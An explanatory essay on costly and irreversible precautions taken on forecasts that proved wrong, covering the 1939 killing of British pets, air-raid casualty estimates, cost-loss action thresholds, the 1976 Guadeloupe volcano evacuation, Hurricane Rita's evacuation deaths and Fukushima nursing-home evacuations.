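# Costly and irreversible precautions taken on forecasts that proved wrong

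## Wrong forecasts, false alarms and steps that cannot be undone

A precaution is a step taken to prevent or reduce a forecast harm before the harm is certain. Officials may empty a city ahead of a hurricane or order a cull ahead of an epidemic. A company may pull a product from the market, or an AI model from use, because of damage it is forecast to do. Sometimes the disaster does not arrive, and the precaution proves expensive or impossible to undo. The people in charge may still have been right to act. "The forecast proved wrong" can mean several things, and holding back can also do irreparable damage.

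Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939. Within about a week, owners who expected German bombers to arrive at once had vets and animal charities kill hundreds of thousands of cats and dogs. The mass bombing of London began a year later, in September 1940. Hilda Kean's history *The Great Cat & Dog Massacre* (2025) gives two figures for the number of animals killed. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA) settled on 400,000, about 26% of London's cats and dogs, while its president, Sir Robert Gower, put the number at nearly 750,000. The lower figure covers only London, so the two need not conflict. Kean's *80 years ago* (2019) notes that even the lower figure is more than six times the number of civilian deaths from bombing in Britain during the whole war.

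No law or order required any of this, and owners received mixed advice. In the summer of 1939 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had helped to set up a national committee on animals in air raids. According to RCVS Knowledge's *The National Air Raid Precautions for Animals Committee* (2023), a short history from a veterinary charity, the committee's first pamphlet suggested sending pets to the country. If owners could not do that or place them with neighbours, it added, "it really is kindest to have them destroyed". Many newspapers printed the same advice. Kean quotes the committee telling people who were staying at home not to destroy their animals, and places this before the war. RCVS Knowledge puts the same sentence in a second booklet, which the committee issued to stop the killing. Its dates are unreliable here, since it has Herbert Morrison becoming Minister of Home Security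 in October 1939, a year too early, so it remains unclear which advice came first. Battersea Dogs' Home urged owners to take their animals home again, and the National Canine Defence League ran out of chloroform.

The fear rested on a calculation that Richard Titmuss traces in two chapters of his official history of Britain's wartime social services (1950), *The Expected Attack* and *The Expected Consequences*. In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, calculated a casualty rate from the sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18. An estimated 21 tons of bombs had killed or injured 1,088 people, or 52 per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to 50. Officials kept using this rate as their forecasts of bomb tonnage rose. The 1924 estimate assumed 100 tons on the first day. The estimate of March 1939 assumed an average of 700 tons a day for a fortnight, with perhaps 3,500 tons on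 the first day. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, assumed sixty days of attack and estimated 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured. At 50 casualties a ton, those totals imply 600 tons a day. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

The evidence for the multiplier was weak from the start. Titmuss points out that the 1,088 casualties included 130 people hit by Britain's own anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter, and that another official count put the bombs at about 24.5 tons. With both corrections, the ratio drops to about 38. Late in 1938 the Home Office instead raised the multiplier to 72 casualties a ton, based on a few raids on Barcelona that March. About six months later it received figures for Barcelona covering almost the whole of the Spanish civil war, which gave a rate of 17.2. Titmuss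 could not establish whether the departments planning hospitals ever saw these figures. In a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*, he reports that the rate in London and other large cities in 1940–41 was between 15 and 20.

Pet owners knew none of these numbers, because the government did not share its conclusions with the public. But they had heard other warnings. Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", and two years later Winston Churchill said three or four million people would be driven out of London. There was also a steady supply of similar books, films and articles. Titmuss finds no substantial difference between what officials and ordinary people expected.

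### Four outcomes

The outcome depends on whether anyone takes the precaution and whether the event comes. Suppose the precaution costs 10 units and would completely prevent a loss of 100.

| | The event comes | The event does not come |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution taken | Loss prevented: cost 10, regret 0 | False alarm: cost 10, regret 10 |
| No precaution | Miss: cost 100, regret 90 | Nothing happens: cost 0, regret 0 |

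A false alarm is a precaution against an event that did not then occur. A miss is an event that occurred when no adequate precaution was in place. Decision theorists define regret as the difference between the result of one's choice and the best result available in the state of the world that occurred. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. If the event occurs, a person who did nothing has a regret of 90, because the best choice was to pay 10. If it does not occur, a person who took the precaution has a regret of 10, because the best choice was to pay nothing. Regret in this sense is a quantity, but some families also felt regret in the ordinary sense. Kean writes that the art critic Brian Sewell kept a "cold, hard, vengeful aversion" in his memory from the killing of his own dog.

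Nobody knows the regret in advance, so the choice between the two rows depends on the action threshold, the lowest probability of the event at which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting.

Specialists in disaster warnings use some of these words differently. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for a research centre at University College London, uses "false alarm" for a warning that no event follows, whether or not anyone acted on it. It uses "near miss" for an event that came without a warning and could have done harm but did not. Whether people acted on a warning matters in practice, because a warning that everybody ignores damages little except credibility, while people have to give something up to take a precaution.

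Whether a case counts as a false alarm depends on how the event is worded. The killing of the pets was a false alarm if the event is the mass bombing of London within weeks, but not if it is mass bombing at some point in the war, which did happen. An owner deciding in the first week of September needed a forecast for the coming weeks, because if the bombing was a year away, there was a year to find the animal another home.

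The same forecast can produce both a false alarm and a miss. Planners preparing for enormous numbers of dead gave little thought to survivors who would lose their homes. *Arithmetic of Stress* estimates that a ton of high explosive dropped on a large city forced about eighty people out of their homes temporarily and another thirty-five permanently. The authorities had far more hospital beds than the raids required, and the scale of homelessness surprised them.

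### Four meanings of a wrong forecast

Some forecasts are definite and prove wrong. In September 1938 the medical director of a well-known London clinic wrote to the Ministry of Health that on the declaration of war "there must be an immediate inundation with cases of neurosis". No such inundation followed when war came. A committee of eminent psychiatrists had suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which on the government's figures meant three to four million cases in six months. Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found that the general fear of a collapse in morale rested on little except instinctive opinion. The ministry also had evidence against the psychiatrists' view, since a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona had reported in May 1939 that the civil war brought no marked increase in acute mental illness. The clinic director's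 prediction was definite enough for one outcome to refute it. Titmuss is more careful on the wider question of morale, because Londoners never faced an attack as early or as heavy as the experts feared.

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a forecaster correctly gives a disaster a 10% chance, nothing happens nine times out of ten. One quiet outcome hardly separates this forecaster from a rival who said 1%, because the first gave it a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99. It takes many forecasts to tell them apart. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated disasters and none occurs. If the 10% figures were right, the chance of that would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so there is good reason to think the forecaster overstates danger. Forecasters call the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration.

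Mackie compares a proper warning to fire insurance. A quiet outcome does not prove the warning wrong, just as a house that does not burn does not prove the policy a mistake. The comparison holds for a warning that stated its uncertainty, but it is harder to defend the 1939 forecasts this way. The Air Staff wrote of what the Germans "might" do without saying how likely it was. No outcome could prove such a forecast wrong, and it did not help readers decide how much to sacrifice. As the estimates passed between departments, even the "might" gradually disappeared. The Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the estimates, and Titmuss observes that people sometimes took statements of possibility for statements of fact.

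An event can also come later than forecast, or in a weaker form. The bombing of Britain is mainly an example of this. The planners had feared close to 10,000 tons of bombs on London in the first fortnight, but piloted aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the entire war. The forecast was 600,000 deaths in sixty days, and about 60,000 civilians died in more than five years.

A precaution that people will not keep up for long can fail just because the danger comes later than forecast. In December 1939 the Minister of Health told the Commons that about 1,230,000 people had left the danger areas of England and Wales under the government's scheme and that about 540,000 had already returned, according to Hansard (1939), the parliamentary record. By the following February, 146,000 of the mothers who had left with children had returned and 20,200 remained away, according to Hansard (1940).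 Nearly nine in ten of these mothers had gone home seven months before the heavy raids on London started.

An event that the precaution itself prevented is the hardest to recognise. Sornette (2003), in *Critical Market Crashes*, imagines a researcher who correctly forecasts a stock-market crash. If enough investors heed the warning in time, the bubble deflates, no crash follows, and the theory looks unreliable. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, explains that separating an error in the forecast from the effect of the forecast requires knowing what would have happened without it, which observation alone cannot show.

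The pet owners cannot use this defence, because killing their pets could not have prevented air raids. It has some force for human casualties. Titmuss thinks that government measures to protect civilians may explain part of the gap between the 50 to 72 casualties per ton of bombs that officials expected and the 15 to 20 that occurred. Casualty rates in London fell steeply even a few miles from the centre, so moving people a short distance saved lives. But Titmuss also blames the uncritical use of old figures and an inflated idea of German air power, and he does not say how much of the gap each accounts for.

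### Degrees of irreversibility

A step is irreversible if no one can undo it at a reasonable cost once the forecast turns out to be wrong. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, with death and the destruction of unique things at the extreme. An owner whose dog had been killed could buy another companion in 1940, but could not bring the first dog back to life.

Money already spent is gone too, but whoever is paying can usually stop, and the spending may leave something useful behind. Titmuss reports in *Hospitals in Transition* that in the autumn of 1939 the government was paying hospitals £100,000 a week for beds meant to stay empty. The government did reduce the number of reserved beds, and the emergency hospitals went on to treat large numbers of sick and wounded soldiers.

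Other losses can be reversed, but only slowly. London's school and hospital dental service had the equivalent of 59 full-time dentists before the war, but only about eight in March 1940, after staff had moved to other duties. *Evacuation and the Social Services* reports that medical inspection of schoolchildren in the evacuated areas was not roughly back to normal until about mid-1941. Businesses also lost their position gradually. Of the 3,600 that left London in September 1939, only 600 had returned by mid-January, according to The Spectator's *Evacuated Businesses and Civil Servants* (1940).

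False alarms can also reduce people's trust in later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of tornado warnings that prove false raises expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But according to Mackie, after a single false alarm people usually respond to the next warning as before if they understand what went wrong.

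A measure that looks easy to reverse can still do permanent harm to some people. To make room for air-raid victims, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients in roughly two days. Reopening a ward even a week later would not undo the growth of an untreated tumour. Titmuss quotes a hospital almoner (social worker) who saw patients with early, operable cancer go home untreated and highly infectious tuberculosis patients return to crowded homes with young children. Over the whole war, hospitals treated about 40% fewer civilian air-raid casualties than the number of patients they had sent home in those two days.

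Waiting can also be irreversible, because it uses up lead time, the time between a warning and the last moment at which the precaution still works. For fifteen years British planners held that London had to be evacuated before the first attack. One reason, according to a 1931 government study described in *The Expected Attack*, was that the opening raids might put every main-line railway terminus in the capital out of action. In the autumn of 1939 ministers dropped the principle of evacuating before an attack and decided to move no more children until bombs were falling, although the Air Staff had not lowered its estimates. Titmuss writes that the ministers changed their minds largely because of the state in which the first evacuees had arrived and the complaints that followed.

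Pet owners could more easily wait. A dog alive in October could still go to the country, or to a vet if a bomb injured it, and the animals' committee was planning for such injuries. Some of the animals that stayed did die, including a dog, Gyp, and a cat, Timmy, whom Kean mentions as lost by a couple in Bethnal Green in the bombing. But killing a pet on the first day made certain a loss that might never have happened if the owner had kept it. Evacuating children early, by contrast, was easier to reverse than waiting, because they could come home by train if they had left London too soon but could not leave by train once bombs had wrecked the stations.

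## How likely must the danger be before acting pays?

British planners in 1939 had forecasts of casualties but no estimate of how likely the raids were, so they could not weigh the forecasts against the cost of emptying London. Besides a probability, the comparison requires three numbers: the cost of the precaution (C), the loss if the event happens and nobody has prepared (L), and the precaution's effectiveness (e), which is the share of that loss it prevents.

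If the event has probability p, doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. Acting costs C whatever happens, plus the part of the loss that the precaution fails to prevent, so its expected cost is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is cheaper when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It equals the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

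A precaution that costs 50 and would prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000 saves 800 if the event happens, so acting pays on average when the probability is above 50/800, or 6.25%. At a probability of 3%, doing nothing costs 30 on average and acting costs 56, including the expected loss that the precaution doesn't prevent. At 20%, doing nothing costs 200 and acting costs 90.

A threshold this low means many false alarms. A town that acts sixteen times, each time on a forecast of exactly 6.25%, should expect one disaster and fifteen false alarms. It spends 16 × 50 = 800 on precautions and saves 800 when the disaster comes, so it breaks even. Each false alarm has a regret of 50, so fifteen have a total regret of 750. That equals the regret of one miss, in which the town loses 1,000 when acting would have held the cost to 250. If the town also acts on forecasts well above 6.25%, false alarms will make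 up a smaller share of its record.

Effectiveness matters as much as cost. If bad roads would let the precaution prevent only 40% of the loss, the threshold doubles to 12.5%. If it would prevent less than 5%, it is not worth taking even when the event is certain.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model and use it to work out what a forecast is worth to its user. The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström set out the reasoning in the 1920s. A common illustration is a fruit grower who decides each evening whether to heat the orchard against frost. Growers with different heating bills and crops should act at different probabilities, so a forecaster serves them better by publishing the probability than by deciding for all of them whether to warn.

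### Woo's criterion for volcanoes

*Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) applies the model to evacuating towns around a volcano. Suppose N people leave and each loses R on average in income and disruption. If the volcano erupts, a share E of them owe their lives to the evacuation, and society is willing to pay V to save a life. The cost is NR and the loss prevented is NEV. N cancels out, so the threshold probability of an eruption is R/(EV). E already accounts for the evacuation's effectiveness, because it is the share of people the eruption would have killed multiplied by the share who get out in time.

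Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, did this calculation for Vesuvius. They took V, the value of a life, from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move permanently out of the red zone, the area that officials would evacuate before an eruption. That is about €8,600 per person for a family of 3.5. Vesuvius has had three large eruptions in 2,000 years, which gives a 0.15% chance per year. Over an average resident's remaining 40 years, and with about 15% of the area in the path of the flows of hot gas and ash, the chance of dying is about 1%. Paying €8,600 to remove a 1% risk of death implies a value of €860,000 per life, which they rounded down to €800,000. A three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per person in lost output. If evacuation would save the lives of 10% of evacuees in an eruption, the threshold probability of an eruption is 8,000/(0.1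 × 800,000), or 10%.

Marzocchi and Woo observe that scientists consider 10% a low level of confidence, though people who live under the volcano may find even 5% intolerable. They would set a lower threshold for frail people, and so evacuate them earlier, because an eruption would kill more of them. The formula can also rule out an evacuation. Only an exceptionally large eruption of Vesuvius would reach the outer zone around it, and they put the chance that any given eruption would be that large at about 10%. Even if an eruption were certain, evacuating that zone would not be worthwhile unless more than 10% of the people there would owe their lives to leaving.

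Marzocchi and Woo acknowledge that many people object to putting a price on a life. The usual reply is that V is the value placed on a small reduction in risk spread over many people, not on any particular person's life. Officials also imply a value even if they don't write one down. On the Vesuvius figures, an official who refuses to evacuate until the probability reaches 20% is valuing a life at €400,000.

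Marzocchi and Woo's method is easier to criticize. It relies on the €30,000 that one government chose to offer for a permanent move. If the government had offered €15,000, V would have halved and the threshold would have doubled, even though the volcano would have been just as dangerous and the residents would have valued their lives just as much.

Wild and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people built on a volcanic field. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, the threshold varies widely with the assumed length of the evacuation and value of a life. It is about 0.3% for a one-month evacuation with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million, and about 2% for three months and NZ$1.8 million, or 25 times GDP per head. These figures are far below 10% because they refer to the chance of the eruption striking a particular place, not the chance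 of an eruption somewhere. Wild and colleagues add that lost GDP per head leaves out much of the cost, including accommodation, transport, stress and the damage to industries that lose their staff. Some people also die as a result of being evacuated. Counting any of these harms raises C and therefore raises the threshold.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean. About 75,000 people lived around it in 1976. It had last erupted fresh magma in about 1530. Its eruptions since then had been phreatic, in which underground heat turns water to steam that blows out old rock. But people remembered Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre in 1902. SEAN's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption* (1976), a set of Smithsonian Institution bulletins, reported that the new activity seemed to be following the pattern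 of the earlier steam eruptions, but also classed La Soufrière with the volcanoes of Martinique and St Vincent as "capable of extremely violent activity".

The unrest built up over a year. Instruments normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month, according to Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*. They recorded 296 in a swarm at the end of 1975 and 2,713 between March and early July 1976. In November 1975 Michel Feuillard, who ran the local observatory, warned the prefect (the French state's representative on the island), and the prefect asked for an evacuation plan. In May 1976 the French president visited and asked for a policy of zero risk. On 8 July the volcano exploded without immediate warning and darkened the area for twenty minutes. About 25,000 people fled without being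 ordered to, and two days later the prefect asked them to resume normal life.

Haroun Tazieff, a celebrated volcanologist, arrived on 13 July. He headed the volcanology service of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), which was responsible for the observatory. Tazieff (1976), in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*, put the probability of an eruption within several days at almost zero. The ash was old rock, the gases had been no hotter than boiling water, and the water coming from the vents had become much less acidic within three days. The earthquakes were deep enough that any rising magma would need months to arrive. He expected at least two days between the first signs of an eruption and its climax, so one could assume a week of calm and renew the assumption each day. He explained that he had been categorical because he wanted to shorten the evacuation.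 But he also conceded in the report that the meaning of the continuing earthquakes was unclear and that the longer-term risks were serious.

The explosions resumed on 24 July. Two days later Tazieff reassured the prefect and left for Ecuador. On 10 August John Tomblin, who headed the Seismic Research Unit in Trinidad, put the chance that magma was present at 25% and the chance of a large eruption if it was present at 50%, which together give a 12.5% chance of a large eruption. On 12 August scientists reported that 40% of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would have meant new magma close to the surface. Robert Brousse, the head of the government's scientific committee, now agreed with Tomblin and Feuillard that an eruption might be imminent. On 15 August the three men told officials that the process was irreversible, and the prefect ordered everyone out. By nine that evening 73,600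 people had left, including those who had gone since 12 August, and about 2,000 had refused.

Public statements then described a much greater danger than Tomblin's figures indicated. Brousse expected a 30-megaton explosion. The prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

Claude Allègre had become director of the IPGP on 8 August, which made him Tazieff's superior. Tazieff returned on 29 August and contradicted Brousse. The next day, Allègre and Tazieff were at the summit during the second-largest explosion of the crisis, which injured Tazieff. A week later Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff proposing to abolish Tazieff's service, which he called skeletal, and to take charge of the institute's volcano work himself for the time being. In mid-September Allègre and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic reading and that major events were likely within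 weeks or months. Within days, though, Allègre told the prefect that the ash contained no fresh glass. The glass in the August sample had probably come from the 1530 deposits. In October Tazieff attacked the institute over the error, and its board dismissed him as head of its volcano observatories.

The quarrel was partly about power, but it also raised two real questions. Beauducel and Besson (2008), in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)*, identify them as whether magma was rising and how much warning a dangerous eruption would give. A full evacuation needed three days, and Tazieff's own report allowed for as little as two days' warning.

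The authorities asked for outside advice, and an international committee chaired by the American geophysicist Frank Press met from 15 to 18 November. It endorsed the August evacuation but could not decide whether steam or magma was driving the activity. It judged the direct risk to be low by then and recommended that people go home. The evacuation officially ended in mid-December. Steam explosions resumed in January, just after people had returned, and continued until 1 March 1977, but no magma erupted.

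The eruption killed nobody. Hincks and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation cost $342 million, about 60% of the island's annual GDP, not counting uninsured belongings and livestock. According to Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015), in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, the evacuation also reinforced an existing policy of moving the banana port from the town of Basse-Terre to Pointe-à-Pitre, which helped ruin the town's economy.

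### What the evidence supported in August 1976

Hincks and colleagues tried to work out what probability of an eruption the observations of the time justified. They built a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each link carries conditional probabilities. Some variables, such as earthquakes, gas and glass in the ash, could be observed in 1976, while others, such as rising magma, had to be inferred. Over two days in November 2007, seven volcanologists, including Hincks and colleagues, estimated the conditional probabilities. For example, they estimated how likely the ground was to deform if magma had entered at depth. Each expert gave a central estimate and a range, and the team pooled the answers with equal weight. The team then entered the observations date by date to calculate the probability of each kind of eruption within three months, running the network 10,000 times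 to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result.

Until early July 1976 the probability of a magmatic eruption was very probably below 1%. After the first explosion it rose to about 30%, dipped slightly in mid-August and peaked at the end of the month. For 31 August the network's estimates were about 40% for a magmatic eruption or blast and 50% for no eruption at all. These estimates supported neither Tazieff's confidence nor the prefect's.

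There are reasons to treat these figures cautiously. The network gave a probability of only about 10% to what happened over the next three months, a series of steam explosions. The paper acknowledges that the model did not account for the explosions already under way, and that some of the probabilities may be too high. The experts also knew in 2007 about Mount St Helens, Pinatubo and Montserrat, where magma followed the steam within months, and this may have made them more pessimistic than a careful observer in 1976. Tazieff had cited Montserrat, whose volcano began erupting in 1995, as an island where earthquakes came to nothing. The three volcanoes are famous because they erupted, so they are a poor guide to how often steam explosions lead to something worse. La Soufrière had produced five steam eruptions since 1690 without magma following, but five are too few to rule out a 10% risk, since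 at that risk the chance of no magma in all five is 0.9^5, or 59%.

Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was rational and defensible. Judging that requires C and L as well as a probability, because the threshold depends on them. With the Vesuvius figures for the value of a life and the share of people saved, the threshold is 10% if people stay away for three months. Tomblin's 12.5% is just above that, and the reconstructed figure of nearly 30% is well above it. If officials had expected people to be away for six months, the threshold would have been 20%, above Tomblin's estimate but below the reconstructed one.

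The evacuation is harder to justify at its actual cost, which was about $4,650 per evacuee. If $342 million was 60% of GDP, then GDP was about $570 million, or some $1,750 for each of roughly 325,000 inhabitants. Each evacuee's absence therefore cost more than two and a half years of average output, whereas the formula had assumed three or six months' worth. If a life is valued at 25 times annual output per head and an eruption would have killed 10% of the evacuees had they stayed, the threshold is above 100%, so the evacuation would not have been worth its cost even if an eruption had been certain. At a probability of 30%, it would have been worth its cost only if the eruption would have killed more than a third of the evacuees, or if a life on Guadeloupe is valued at far more than 25 times the local annual income.

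A blast like that of 1902 might well have killed a third of them. There is also an obvious case against valuing islanders' lives by the island's income, because the government responsible for them was in Paris. No one could have known on 15 August that the bill would reach $342 million, since much of it depended on how long people stayed away. The order to leave passes the test on what officials could reasonably have estimated that day. The case for keeping people away for the whole four to six months, at the price Guadeloupe paid, is much weaker.

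### Where the rule fails

The fruit grower knows what the crop is worth, pays for both the heating and the frost damage, and decides again the next evening. The prefect of Guadeloupe had to act without knowing how large the loss might be. In the running example, if L might be anything from 250 to 4,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 25% down to about 1.6%, so a forecast of 6% doesn't show whether acting pays. Westercamp (1976) conceded in *Dynamismes éruptifs et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière de Guadeloupe*, a geological survey report for the prefecture, that any map of the danger zones was rather subjective given the knowledge of the time.

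Setting the loss, V, at infinity to be safe makes things worse, because the threshold for acting falls to zero. The president's demand for zero risk amounts to this, and it would mean nobody could ever live near La Soufrière. The government did not follow that standard in December, when it sent people home while the volcano was still active.

The rule also adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. Suppose farmers bear the whole cost of 50 but would suffer only 100 of the loss of 1,000. Their own threshold is 50/(0.8 × 100), or 62.5%, while everyone else gains from the precaution at any probability above zero. The threshold of 6.25% is right for the total but suits neither group. Marzocchi and Woo suggest that paying evacuees an allowance lowers the threshold by reducing what leaving costs them. But the allowance moves that cost to taxpayers, so it lowers the threshold for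 society as a whole only to the extent that it makes the evacuation more effective by persuading more people to leave.

Finally, the formula assumes a single choice between acting now and never acting. Tazieff argued that people could wait at home as long as they were sure to get enough warning of an eruption. The prefect also had to keep deciding after 15 August, because a probability high enough to justify leaving then could not by itself justify staying away in November. Recorded earthquakes fell from 5,989 in August to 2,315 in October and 1,040 in November, while people away from their farms and shops kept losing income. From early September the prefect let people back into parts of the zone by day, and in October he allowed them to stay overnight in some towns. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, treats the return as a separate decision to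 weigh, particularly where farmers and others stand to lose their livelihoods.

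## Counting the harm the precaution does

C, the cost of a precaution, includes more than lost output. An evacuation can also kill people, and some evacuees never get their homes or livelihoods back. A new danger may replace the old one, and many harms keep growing until the precaution ends.

In the running example, a town pays 50 for a precaution that would prevent 80% of a loss of 1,000, so it should act when the probability is above 6.25%. Suppose the 50 covers buses, shelters and lost work, and the evacuation also kills fifteen frail residents. If the town values each life at 2, C rises to 80 and the threshold to 80/800, or 10%. Without the deaths, a forecast of 8% justifies leaving, because the expected cost is 66 for leaving and 80 for staying. Including the deaths raises the expected cost of leaving to 96, which is more than the cost of staying.

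The town has to value a life lost in the evacuation the same as a life saved by it. If deaths were the only thing at stake, that value would cancel out, and the threshold probability would be the number of people the evacuation kills divided by the number it would save if the disaster came.

Some of a precaution's harm occurs only if the disaster arrives. A family stuck in evacuation traffic on a low coastal road may be in more danger than at home if a hurricane hits, but the storm does not harm them if it turns away. This harm lowers e, the precaution's effectiveness, but does not change C.

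### Hurricane Rita, 2005

Rita grew from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane in less than 36 hours on 20 and 21 September 2005, three weeks after Katrina had wrecked New Orleans. According to Click2Houston's *Hurricane Rita 10 years later*, the forecast a few days out predicted landfall between Freeport and Galveston, close to Houston, and officials began evacuating Galveston and parts of Harris County. Click2Houston's *Hurricane Rita* (2013) estimates that between 2.7 and 3.7 million people left the Houston area. The National Hurricane Center's official *Tropical Cyclone Report* (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006) cites media reports that possibly more than two million people evacuated in Texas.

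The computer models had shifted the track south early on 20 September, but early on the 22nd they shifted it back north. By the 23rd, PBS's *Hurricane Rita Weakens Slightly; Bus of Evacuees Catches Fire* (2005) was reporting that Houston and Galveston would escape a direct hit. Rita came ashore early the next morning as a Category 3 hurricane near the Texas–Louisiana border, about 60 nautical miles east of Galveston. That was a small miss for the time. According to Knabb and colleagues, official forecasts made three days ahead had been off by an average of 202 nautical miles over the previous ten years.

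The evacuation killed far more people than the storm did. Knabb and colleagues attribute seven deaths directly to Rita's wind, water and tornadoes. The National Weather Service recorded 49 heat deaths in the Houston area, including a one-year-old boy and a 91-year-old woman, and linked all of them to the evacuation or the journey home. Near Dallas, a bus carrying nursing-home residents caught fire and killed 23 people, sixteen of them aged eighty or over, according to the list in US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas*. The heat and the bus fire alone account for 72 deaths, about ten for every person the storm killed directly. Other people died in ordinary road accidents. The same compilation cites a Houston Chronicle headline from 29 September that put the toll at 107 and attributed much of it to the evacuation.

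These counts may overstate the harm, since some who died on the road might have died at home anyway. Among three million people with a death rate of 7 per 1,000 a year, nearly 60 die on an ordinary day. But staying home would have prevented most of the deaths from heat and fire, so the overstatement is probably small.

Comparing 72 deaths with seven does not show that the evacuation was a mistake, because the seven died in a storm that missed the big city and struck a coast that many people had left. In Cameron Parish, Louisiana, a surge of up to about 15 feet destroyed almost every building in several communities, yet Knabb and colleagues record only one drowning in the state. Louisiana also had smaller evacuations, which probably explain much of the contrast between the destruction and the low death toll there.

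It is useful to compare the deaths the Houston evacuation caused with the deaths a direct hit would have caused if nobody had left. Suppose the evacuation killed 100 people and would have saved 1,000 in a direct hit. Counting lives alone, it was justified if the chance of a direct hit was at least 10%, or at least 20% if it would have saved only 500. Katrina had just killed more than 1,000 people, and Galveston lay close to the center line of the forecast track, so a chance of at least 10% was plausible when the evacuation began.

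That argument is strongest for people on low ground by the sea. The orders covered Galveston and parts of Harris County, so many of the millions on the road had probably left on their own initiative, some from places that no surge could reach. Leaving gave them little benefit, and their cars delayed the people who most needed to leave. Persuading inland families to stay home would have both lowered C and raised e.

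### Nursing homes near Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The next day the government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily. All eight nursing homes in Minamisoma lay in this outer zone. They evacuated their residents anyway, because staff feared the radiation and because food, fuel and medical supplies were running short.

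*Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) uses the records of 715 people who had lived in five of these homes over the previous five years, including 328 who were there on the day of the earthquake. The death rate rose from 14.9 per 100 person-years before the disaster (one person-year is one resident followed for one year) to 39.8 afterwards, which is 2.68 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). Of the 328 residents, 75 died by the end of the study. At the old rate about 28 would have died, so about 47 more died than expected, or one in seven.

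The death rate rose three- to fourfold in three of the homes but did not rise in a fourth, a rehabilitation home. That home had its own medical service, suitable vehicles and help from the government, and it moved its residents once. Three other homes moved their residents some 300 kilometres without government help, to places with only floor mattresses, where medical supplies stopped for three days. Distance had no measurable effect. The risk of death was about twice as high for the first move as for later ones, though this may be partly because the frailest residents had died before the later moves.

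Good care during the journey does not fully explain the differences between homes. Another home also had suitable vehicles and government support, but its death rate still nearly quadrupled. Its residents had needed more intensive care to begin with. Nomura and colleagues also had no comparison group of residents who stayed, so they could not fully separate the effect of the evacuation from the effects of the earthquake's stress and the collapse of services. A later study with such a group followed 1,215 care-home residents until 2013 and also found higher mortality after evacuation. Evacuees were 3.37 times as likely to die as those who stayed, according to *Public health after a nuclear disaster*. The interval is wide, from 1.66 to 6.81, and homes able to keep their residents may have been in better shape.

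Staying would also have exposed residents to radiation. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?* (Murakami et al., 2015) compares the two dangers by total loss of life expectancy, for 191 residents and 184 staff of three homes. Residents lost 11,000 person-days to the hurried evacuation in March, an average of nearly two months each. If everyone had stayed until 20 June and then left in an orderly way, residents and staff together would have lost 27 person-days to radiation. They would have lost 1,100 if each had received a dose of 20 millisieverts, and 5,800 at 100 millisieverts. If the loss grows in proportion to the dose, each person would have had to receive about 190 millisieverts before staying became as harmful as the hurried evacuation.

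Nobody knew in mid-March what the dose would be, but the margin is wide enough to allow for a lot of uncertainty. The comparison assumes that the homes could have stayed supplied and staffed until June, and the 27 person-days exclude any deaths from the later move. Both points matter because supplies were already failing. Still, sending food and medicine into the zone might have saved more lives than evacuating the residents.

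Marzocchi and Woo's argument for moving frail people out early applies to Vesuvius but not to Fukushima. At Fukushima, the move was most dangerous for frail people, while radiation-induced cancers can take decades to develop, longer than most ninety-year-olds will live. A child in the same city faced little danger from the move and had a lifetime in which a cancer could appear, so a single evacuation threshold for a whole city will be wrong for many of its residents.

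Callen and McKenna count about 50 patients who died during or shortly after the evacuation without the medical support they needed. They also point to higher death rates among elderly people who were displaced for a long time, and among those who could not stay where officials had advised prolonged sheltering.

### Relocation and the J-value

The hurried evacuation and the years of displacement need separate justifications. During the first days the reactors were out of control, and the government had to allow for much larger releases than those that followed. Later it could measure the contamination, and the question became whether a known reduction in dose justified the harm of keeping people away, rather than how likely a disaster was.

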